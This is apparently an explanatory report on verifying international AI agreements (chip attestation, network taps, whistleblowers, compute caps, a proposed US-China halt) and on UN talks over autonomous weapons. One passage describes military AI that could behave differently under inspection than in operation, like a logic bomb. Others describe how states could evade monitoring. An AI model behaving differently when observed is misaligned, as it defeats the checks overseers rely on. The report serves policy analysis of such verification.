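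| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Devices on its cables, and the keys to any encrypted traffic | Needs new hardware and new methods of analysis |
| Sensors, plus re-running of past work | Power use and other physical signs, compared with training records | Sensors in its data centres, and confidential checks of its records | Needs new methods and equipment |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff choose to report | Regular contact between staff and inspectors | Could start soon |
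| Interviews | What staff reveal under questioning | Access to staff | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | What spies, intercepted messages and hacking turn up | Nothing | Agencies already do this work |

The chip-based layer relies on secure boot, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could log the chip's work and sign the log with a secret digital key, so that an inspector could confirm which code and data had produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets a program approved by both sides examine encrypted data and release only its conclusion. Lawfare, a law and security website, describes a demonstration of this kind of privacy in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected the code together, then ran it on data they were keeping from one another.

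None of those organizations was trying to cheat. A hostile government would control the building that housed the chips, and perhaps the company that designed them, so it could search for flaws or plant some. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of such features. Engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after the chip is made. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

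Network taps would let inspectors check a rival's computing without trusting its chips. A tap copies a random sample of the data moving between chips, and inspectors compare it with what the declared work should produce. Engineers would have to redesign some of the networking hardware for taps to reach all the traffic, and taps placed further from the chips would miss much of it. Nobody has fully worked out how to prove from traffic alone that a group of chips did only its declared work. A state could also try to disguise forbidden work as permitted work.

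The monitored building doesn't have to be perfectly sealed, though. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that monitoring would be much cheaper to add to existing data centres if small data leaks were tolerated. Copying a model with 70 billion parameters through a leak of 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

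Sensors record power use, temperature and similar signs, which show roughly how much computing took place. To learn what the computing was for, inspectors would take the developer's records, repeat randomly chosen pieces of the training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether the results matched. If the confirmed work explained nearly all the power used, little of it could have gone to secret work. But developers could forge records to pass the test, and even honest developers often use more computing than the training strictly needs. For example, chips repeat some calculations to save memory, so a training run that needs 10²⁵ operations (single arithmetic steps) in theory may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. A cheater could claim waste that never happened and use the spare capacity for secret work.

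Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about a violation. The papers that introduced GPT-4 and Gemini list 287 and 1,254 contributors. If each of 287 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94 percent. For a team of 20, it would be 18 percent, or less if the members were loyal and so less likely to report. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence its staff, but teams may shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering, leaving fewer people who could report a violation.

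Interviews can catch people who never meant to confess, because a group has trouble keeping a false story consistent. Well-rehearsed liars may still go undetected. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and his co-authors don't recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the inspected state's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has often learned of nuclear violations from them. However, other countries may not be able to check the agencies' claims, and the inspected state will try to mislead the agencies.

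Combining layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example of an arms deal, the monitor had to detect at least 39 percent of failed attempts to cheat. Two independent layers that each detected 25 percent would together detect 44 percent. But a small, loyal team could defeat both a whistleblower programme and interviews, so using both would add less than this calculation suggests.

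### What governments could do now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that governments could register chips, count them during inspections and put cameras in data centres within a year or two of deciding to. They expected tamper-proof boxes that enclose an AI chip with a second processor to monitor it to take one to three years, and new AI chips with strong security to take two to five. Preparing to re-run parts of past training would take one to five years, partly because rivals would have to trust the same computers.

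Greater access can make up for missing technology. An inspector who is allowed to read the code running on a chip doesn't need an elaborate sensor, but that code may be among a government's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live at the data centre and have little contact with home until what they had learned was out of date. If AI were advancing quickly, that might take a few months or a couple of years.

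Another proposed method would slow training by limiting communication between chips, and it requires no access to code. Large-scale training usually spreads one job over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, whereas a few dozen to a few hundred chips can run a finished model for its users. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely in groups of, say, 128 and tightly restrict connections between groups. The equipment to do this already exists. But *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, needs much less communication, so the restriction might barely slow that kind of training.

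### An example: a cap on training runs

If the United States and China agreed not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, they would rule out training runs as large as that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took about five times as many. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted an agreement, to be led by the same two countries, that would limit the scale of training and includes verification as a key part.

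Each government would declare where its AI chips are, who owns them and what they are being used for. Developers would keep encrypted records of every large training run. Inspectors would visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the declared chips is there. If 1 percent of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip.

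It would be harder to find out what the other 99 percent had been doing. The largest known data centre in late November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the computing capacity of about 1,475,000 H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. Its computers could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), about one and a half times the average electricity use of San Diego. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training runs at 40 percent of that speed, Colossus 2 could reach the cap in two days.

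A forbidden run would therefore take up only about 2 percent of Colossus 2's capacity over 90 days. To rule one out, inspectors would have to account for about 98 percent of the work done there. Baker and his co-authors expect sensors to leave significant margins of error. The largest data centres, though the easiest to find, have the most room for hidden work. If a government broke the agreement openly, an inspector who came once a month would probably arrive after the run had finished.

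The search for undeclared chips would start at the factories. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could follow each new chip from there to the end of its life. They would have much more trouble with chips sold before the agreement, which nobody has tracked centrally. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. To reach the cap in 90 days, a cheater would need the equivalent of about 32,000 H100s, or 1.6 percent of those shipments.

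Inspectors could also look for hidden buildings. The table shows how large a secret site would have to be to reach various caps in 90 days. The lower power figures assume chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, and the higher ones assume chips like those in Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the Horinger site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW.

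| Cap, in operations | H100 equivalents needed | Power for the computers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 to 7 MW |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 27 to 68 MW |
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 270 to 680 MW |

A secret site able to break the 10²⁶ cap would need at most 40 percent of Horinger's power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that sites under 100 MW are harder to find. Epoch AI's researchers use satellite images, building permits and company statements, and about 80 percent of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. In September their public database covered an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Intelligence agencies have informers and better satellites, but they would be looking for people trying to hide.

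*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that developers could evade limits by spreading training over many small sites instead of using one large building. It recommends chip tracking, financial investigations and protection for whistleblowers. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* adds short-notice inspections of any site that either country finds suspicious. According to that paper, a distributed training operation is highly unlikely to stay secret if governments use all these methods together. That may be right, but no government has tried them against a determined rival.

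Even accurate totals of computing might not be enough to check limits on AI. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* casts doubt on whether inspectors could rely only on the number of operations a model took, or on how much computing went into training rather than running models. They might have to examine the computations themselves, which would worsen the trade-off between transparency and security.

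### What more efficient training does to a cap

As Barnett warns, training an equally capable model takes fewer operations each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the number falls by a factor of about 3 a year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations three years from now would produce a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁷ operations to train today. A fixed cap on operations would therefore allow increasingly dangerous models.

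To hold abilities at today's level, governments would have to lower the cap to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ within those three years. A cheater could then exceed it with about 1,200 H100 equivalents, which could use as little as 1 MW. Inspectors would have to monitor far more small sites, including some at universities and ordinary companies. Better chips would make cheating cheaper still, since the computing power a dollar buys rises by about 30 percent a year.

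The number of chips is growing too. The computing capacity the world adds each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A secret project of a given size becomes a smaller share of the total each year, so inspectors have to be more accurate to have the same chance of finding it.

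A cap also does not cover improvements that developers make after initial training. They can fine-tune an existing model for a particular task, or give it more computing power while it works on a problem. Both can take much less computing power than training a new model.

Baker and his co-authors conclude that limits on computing power probably can't keep any given AI ability out of reach forever. In their view, inspections could show governments what the newest models can do and give them time to prepare defences before such models spread. Governments could gain more time by restricting chip production, and perhaps also the large experiments that researchers use to find more efficient methods, but these restrictions would be costly.

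Developers with the most chips also benefit from better methods, so the most capable models will probably still come from the largest projects. An agreement meant only to give warning of the next major advance could therefore keep a high threshold and concentrate on those projects. To stop anyone from ever building a particular kind of model, an agreement would have to become stricter every year.

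### How far the nuclear comparison helps

Many of these methods have nuclear precedents. The IAEA, for example, already uses tamper-evident cameras. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Mauricio Baker, 2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec) examines the agency's tools one by one for lessons about AI.

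*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) argues that AI specialists often confuse two kinds of nuclear inspection. The IAEA checks whether a country is diverting material from civilian uses to weapons. Arms-control inspectors check whether rivals are keeping to limits they negotiated with each other, such as a ban on a type of missile. A register of AI chips resembles the IAEA's accounts of uranium, but a cap agreed between the United States and China would be arms control, and the two governments would have to negotiate every detail themselves.

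Panda and McKeon, two nuclear specialists, call definitions both annoying and critical. For example, if a developer trains a model up to the cap and trains it further a year later, negotiators have to decide whether that counts as one run or two. Panda and McKeon think politics has obstructed nuclear inspections more than technical problems have, and they expect the same with AI. They still want the technical work to start now, even if an agreement looks unlikely.

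A 1963 dispute shows how political the technical questions can be. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete test ban would have needed on-site inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from a scientist. Each was a judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

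Daley examines a less demanding agreement than a cap. The United States and China could still train models of any size, but would have to declare large runs in advance and let a joint technical office monitor them. This would give each side warning of what the other was doing and reduce the danger of a sudden shock. But Daley expects a country to accept such an agreement only if it doesn't think a small temporary lead will become a lasting monopoly.

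That condition is also why Daley applies the nuclear analogy only to methods, not to strategy. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other, but rivals in AI may not accept anything similar. Daley adds that progress on one inspection problem can worsen another. An AI system that is better at spotting violations in a rival's records will also be better at working out the rival's secrets from them.

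Some Chinese and Western researchers are already working on these problems together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think verification could help the United States and China cooperate on more risks. They want governments to turn broad aims into specific claims that someone can check, and they discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They acknowledge that some methods are much less mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research, testing and contact with officials and companies.

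Their paper doesn't commit either government, but experts have helped prepare the way for agreements before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later a long-delayed treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force.

### Weapons that leave fewer traces

Monitoring large data centres is most relevant to the fear that one state will gain a decisive advantage from the most advanced AI. It reveals much less about autonomous weapons, which can run on cheap computers like the one in the Zaporizhzhia drone. A drone that chooses its own targets may look identical to one with a remote pilot, and its owner can update the software to change how it works after inspectors leave.

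Reading an AI system's software might not show whether it complies with a limit either. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares military AI to a logic bomb, malicious code that does nothing unusual until triggered. Inspectors would have to rule out that a system behaves differently in operation than under observation. A captured drone may reveal more, but only after its owner has built and used it. Baker and his co-authors think inspectors could check some limits on large models specialized for military use, for example by looking for weapons data in their training, but add that small models may be enough for many narrow military tasks.

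Someone who uses an existing model to help make another weapon may leave almost no physical trace. Asking about a pathogen takes very little computing power, and a small model can run on a laptop. The best evidence is often in the records of the company that provides the model. Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored hackers in 2025 because they were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had a record of their requests.

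## The negotiations on autonomous weapons

Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. On 21 November 2026, 128 countries gave themselves two more years to draft an international instrument and left open whether it would be binding. Autonomous weapons are a harder test of prevention than blinding lasers were, because armies already use them and expect to need more.

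### How the veto works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty covering weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Its members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon and have adopted five so far, including one on blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so any country can block a proposal.

A protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, so Russia or the United States could let the others adopt one without joining it themselves. But each has reasons to block it. A protocol would give courts, campaigners and other governments an agreed standard for judging every army, and allies that joined might refuse to take part in operations that broke it.

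Members held three informal expert meetings between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they agreed on guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they gave the group three years to write "elements of an instrument", and it spent 30 days on this in formal session. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in March that governments would realistically miss that deadline, according to ThePrint.

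Support for a treaty still grew. By August 2026 more than 70 countries had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign organizations. In November the coalition counted 98 countries that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, which is a looser criterion than being ready to negotiate on that text. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the opponents, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report published in The Jerusalem Post.

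In the final week, the need for consensus limited what that majority could achieve. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed negotiating a binding protocol. Russia held up the conference on Monday by blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was then weakened. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term that nobody in the room seemed able to explain. Overnight it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions", and then, at about two in the morning, a promise to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three both had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

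Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called the result a significant step forward. He told AFP that the next stage should work out which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which they allow with limits, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The expert group will write the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). That recommendation will also need the members' consensus, so the countries that blocked a treaty in November can do so again in 2028.

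### What the draft rules would ban and require

The experts did agree on a description of the weapons, after failing to for years. Their report of 4 September 2026 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results, without intervention by a human operator.

Before the group adopted this wording, the chair put two clarifications on the record, according to a United Nations transcript. First, the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Second, it matters who picks the target. A weapon may fall outside the description if soldiers have chosen the particular enemy formation it attacks, but it falls within the description if they have specified only a class of targets and the weapon decides which members to hit. On that reading, the rules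 would probably cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because its software chose what to hit at the petrol station. They would probably not cover the more common drones that steer themselves only after a pilot has picked the target.

The lawyer Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), thinks the description leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The new wording requires only that they operate together. In a modern army, one sensor may find a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire, so the combination can change from one attack to the next. Taken literally, the description might require a government to legally review a radar or a data-processing program merely because it could supply data to an autonomous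 weapon.

The *Rolling text* (2025), the December 2025 working draft from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), sets out the proposed rules in detail. A later version, the draft report of July 2026, also required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) supported that version as a basis for a treaty but proposed stricter rules in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

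| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Position of the ICRC, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Ban on use; states also refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring them, apart from a few for training and countermeasures | Keep the prohibitions |
| Attacks whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit | Ban | Keep the ban |
| Weapons that target people | No special rule | Ban on developing or using them |
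| Permitted targets | Military objects, within a defined perimeter | Only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships |
| Human control | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Keep the requirement and all its details |

Under the December draft, human control would mean that commanders limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and that a human assesses whether the attack is legal. The weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and it would need an off switch or a way to disable itself. A person would not have to approve every shot. For example, a commander could comply by sending a drone to destroy up to five tanks in a certain valley within the next hour, then doing nothing more.

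The ICRC's stricter rule on targets addresses mistakes that this sort of control would miss. A warship is always military, but a bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target only while it carries them, and its passengers may be civilians by the time a weapon finds it. The problem is worse for weapons that target people, because a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is no longer a lawful target but may look much like one who is still fighting.

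At the September session, the United States and Russia forced out a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to a Washington Post investigation cited in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026), citing the same investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats rewrote the text in the last 15 hours and deleted a demand that the weapons be "predictable and reliable". The ICRC had listed predictability among the elements that negotiators must keep. Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for a treaty in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

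Governments also disagree about what the remaining words mean. Türkiye said it would join the consensus only on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond existing law, and that "must" merely restates obligations a country already has. An agreement read this way has almost no depth by the measure Downs and his co-authors proposed for treaties, because it would not require any country to change its behavior.

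### What armies already do

Claims about autonomous weapons in battle are hard to check because an observer usually can't see whether a person or a program chose the target. In 2021 a UN panel on Libya reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, used there in 2020, could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. The Zaporizhzhia attack is much better documented because Kramer interviewed Ukrainian officers and drone experts about it.

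The war in Ukraine also shows why armies want autonomy. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, but jamming these links doesn't stop a drone that can finish an attack alone. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimated in 2025 that software able to follow a chosen target raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which would reduce the number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. This software doesn't choose targets, but a drone that can recognize a tank well enough to follow it is close to being able to search for one.

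AI also helps people decide whom to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and one said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts check every target independently. If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly, and the officers who approved the names had little control over the decisions.

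American forces have used a general-purpose model in a similar supporting role. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* cites press reports that they used Anthropic's Claude to assess intelligence, plan strikes and simulate battles during operations against Iran. Claude ran inside Maven, a military planning system made by Palantir. These uses do not make Claude an autonomous weapon under the UN description, and most of the draft rules would not cover it.

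Activists in Geneva said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but were not yet in wide use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Their use may spread. DefenseScoop reports that an internal Pentagon memo of 30 November, nine days after the conference, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the American military's drone efforts together. If it meets that target, the command will have been operating for more than a year when the experts' mandate ends. By then, governments may find autonomous weapons as hard to give up as nuclear weapons had become by the 1960s.

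### Anthropic's refusal

If governments won't limit themselves, the companies that supply them might refuse to help. Anthropic tried this by seeking assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, at least until its models were reliable enough. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which cuts it off from military contracts.

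Two courts have since reached different results. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under another law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

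The government can reasonably argue that it, rather than a supplier, should set the limits on how a weapon is used. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon but have no say over a software supplier, and no general wants to discover in wartime that a contractor objects to the mission. But this argument doesn't show that there should be no limits, and no international rule imposed the ones that Anthropic's contract terms would have set.

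A refusal by one company can't replace a rule between states. In 2025 the Pentagon had given contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so if one refused, it had three other suppliers of frontier models. An American company's refusal also has no effect on Russia. And an autonomous drone doesn't need a frontier model, as the cheap computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone shows. If all the leading developers refused, they could probably delay the use of the most capable models in weapons. But each would know that the first to give in would win the contracts, and the appeals court's reasoning gives the Pentagon a further reason to prefer suppliers that keep no ability to refuse.

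### Nuclear launch and the Shenzhen statement

The United States and China reached their first agreement in this area in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia had not.

This promise was easy to make because few leaders would want a computer to be able to start a nuclear war without them, whatever their rivals do. The exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can respond. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for that situation in the 1980s. If sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership was lost, Perimeter could pass the authority to launch to a few officers in a bunker. By most accounts, a human would still have made the final decision.

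The promise doesn't cover the information a leader uses to decide. Suppose an AI warning system detects every real attack but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million. About 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A president who had learned to trust the system and had ten minutes to decide would keep formal control but add little safety. Human control helped in 1983 because Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, doubted his computer's warning of a missile attack.

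Two years later the promise became broader and vaguer. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described their agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version would require a person to be involved in every drone strike. The other two would permit the attack in Zaporizhzhia, since nobody would call an attack by one small drone a major operation.

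Bessent did not say what a human must do to count as involved, or how either country would know whether the other was complying. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. While Bessent was calling the agreement a major achievement, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a negotiation that might have turned the same idea into law. Other governments can still quote the statement in 2027 when the United States argues about human control, and it would be more useful if Beijing and Washington published a common text.

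### Would binding limits help?

Supporters of an early treaty argue that stopping weapons from spreading is easier than taking them back. They also worry about the scale of possible attacks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that autonomy could turn small drones into weapons of mass destruction. A few people might be able to send 10,000 autonomous drones into a city, whereas piloting that many takes thousands of trained people, any of whom might refuse or reveal the plan. If the drones could identify people by age, sex or clothing, the attacker could kill a chosen part of a population and leave the buildings standing. No one has carried out such an attack, and defenders would shoot down or disable many of the drones. But mass attacks, more than the errors of individual weapons, could bring the harm from autonomous weapons closer to catastrophe. The ICRC adds that police forces,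 criminals and armed groups could also obtain anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

Opponents reply that the weapons may spare civilians. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate said that such systems could significantly reduce harm in war, that existing law already covers them, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The argument that they could reduce harm has merit, even coming from Russia. A machine doesn't panic or take revenge, and it doesn't have to shoot first to save its own life. A drone that strikes only when it recognizes a tank is preferable to shelling the village where the tank is parked.

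However, whether autonomous weapons would be more discriminating depends on how well the software works in smoke, in crowds and against people who are trying to fool it, and no army has published the error rates that would settle the matter. Governments that expect the weapons to be more discriminating should have little trouble accepting a requirement to operate them predictably and reliably, but the United States and Russia reportedly had that requirement deleted. The argument also supports weapons that attack tanks much better than weapons that attack people, because a person who surrenders is no longer a lawful target and the software would have to recognize the surrender.

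A more difficult objection is that nobody could verify a ban, since a software update can make a piloted drone autonomous. The blinding-laser ban has lasted without inspections, but armies want autonomous drones far more than they wanted those lasers. Inspectors could not prevent violations, though a captured drone might sometimes prove one afterwards. Such evidence may be enough to support limits on how armies use the weapons, because a violation of those limits would kill people but not decide the war. It would not protect against the mass attack that Russell fears.

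A complete ban therefore looks out of reach, and the strongest proposal is the ICRC's ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Even that would require a real sacrifice, because small drones attack individual soldiers in Ukraine every day, and an army short of pilots would gain a lot by automating them. China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban, but its version would require no such sacrifice. It has described the banned weapons so narrowly, for example as systems that nobody can switch off after launch, that few armies would want them.

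### Leaving the consensus forum

Countries that want binding rules can negotiate them outside the CCW. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country has a veto there. It passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024, and on 1 December 2025 it adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with the United States and Russia among the six. These resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly can also start treaty negotiations or adopt a finished treaty. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within days the Assembly adopted the text by 154 votes to 3. Russia has never joined that treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it.

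Governments could instead negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for landmines. In 1996 CCW members could agree only on restrictions on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban elsewhere, and signing began 14 months later. Løvold thinks countries serious about limits on AI weapons must now go outside the CCW too. Russia calls the idea counterproductive, and Britain and China also prefer to keep negotiations in the CCW. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* warns against treating a treaty as the only alternative to doing nothing, and SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, notes that governments also have to consider political commitments and other frameworks.

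A treaty among willing states could do some good without the main military powers, because the safe use of these weapons depends more on the combined restraint of all armies than on that of the least careful one. Each army that limits its targets spares some people, whatever the others do. Members could also refuse to export the weapons, and they could write a clear standard without Russia's edits. They could start such a treaty without leaving the Geneva talks, and the prospect of one might make the holdouts there more flexible.

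But a mine has no civilian use, so a country that gave up mines could close the factories that made them. Drones, cameras and small computers will stay on sale everywhere, so any member could rearm quickly. The treaty would also attract mainly the countries with the least to lose. None of the seven governments that proposed negotiations borders Russia, and none is fighting a major war. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have just taken back the right to lay mines because they fear a Russian invasion, so they are unlikely to give up autonomous drones now.

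## Proposed limits on the most advanced AI and how they would be enforced

Limits on frontier AI could start with two countries, because American and Chinese companies train most of the leading models, whereas a treaty on autonomous weapons has to cover every army that can buy small drones. But each government may expect the technology it would be limiting to be decisive, and no court or police force could make either of them comply.

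### A halt led by the United States and China

The strictest detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and two other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The researchers note that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, and argue that no other industry would be allowed to run such a risk.

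The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ cap in the earlier example and lower than what the 2025 models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took to train. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and setting the limit too high would be a worse mistake than setting it too low.

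Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40 percent of full speed, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one.

That margin would shrink if researchers kept finding better training methods. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, in three years the same 16 chips could take 67 days to train a model as capable as one that requires 10²⁴ operations today. A single discovery can also equal about two years of improvement at that rate. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. The draft would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, with exemptions for specialized systems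 such as self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for inspectors to interview. Monitored training runs would be limited to methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be a sign of a violation. A determined government could still evade this part of the draft more easily than any other, because small experiments that need no approval can produce a better algorithm, which the government can store on a memory stick until it decides to use it.

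An executive council would run the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. Both are needed from the start because, by the draft's estimate, a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries but no others might last a couple of years. The two would offer security and access to AI to countries that joined, and put economic pressure on those that refused.

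Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they propose to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add the limits in stages. Past arms control has often worked that way. But chips and methods keep improving during a slow start. They also designed the draft for a world where nobody has yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Once someone has, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would take far more intrusive inspections.

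If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy, sanctions, visa bans and export controls. They could then use whatever other means they had to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, which could include sabotage and military force. They might have little time, because Colossus 2, the huge data centre in Memphis, could pass the draft's upper threshold in about half an hour and complete a training run as large as Grok 4's in ten days. A model of that size is not superintelligence, so a violator would probably need longer, but sanctions take months to have an effect. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

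The halt would end once researchers had a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match what its makers intend, and experts agreed that their methods work for superintelligence. Governments might then build it in a single project under global monitoring. It isn't obvious how researchers could meet these conditions, since they would have to show that their methods work on systems much more capable than any they were allowed to build. Some companies hope that AI will do most of the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak for the job or impossible to trust, and that stronger ones are more dangerous to create.

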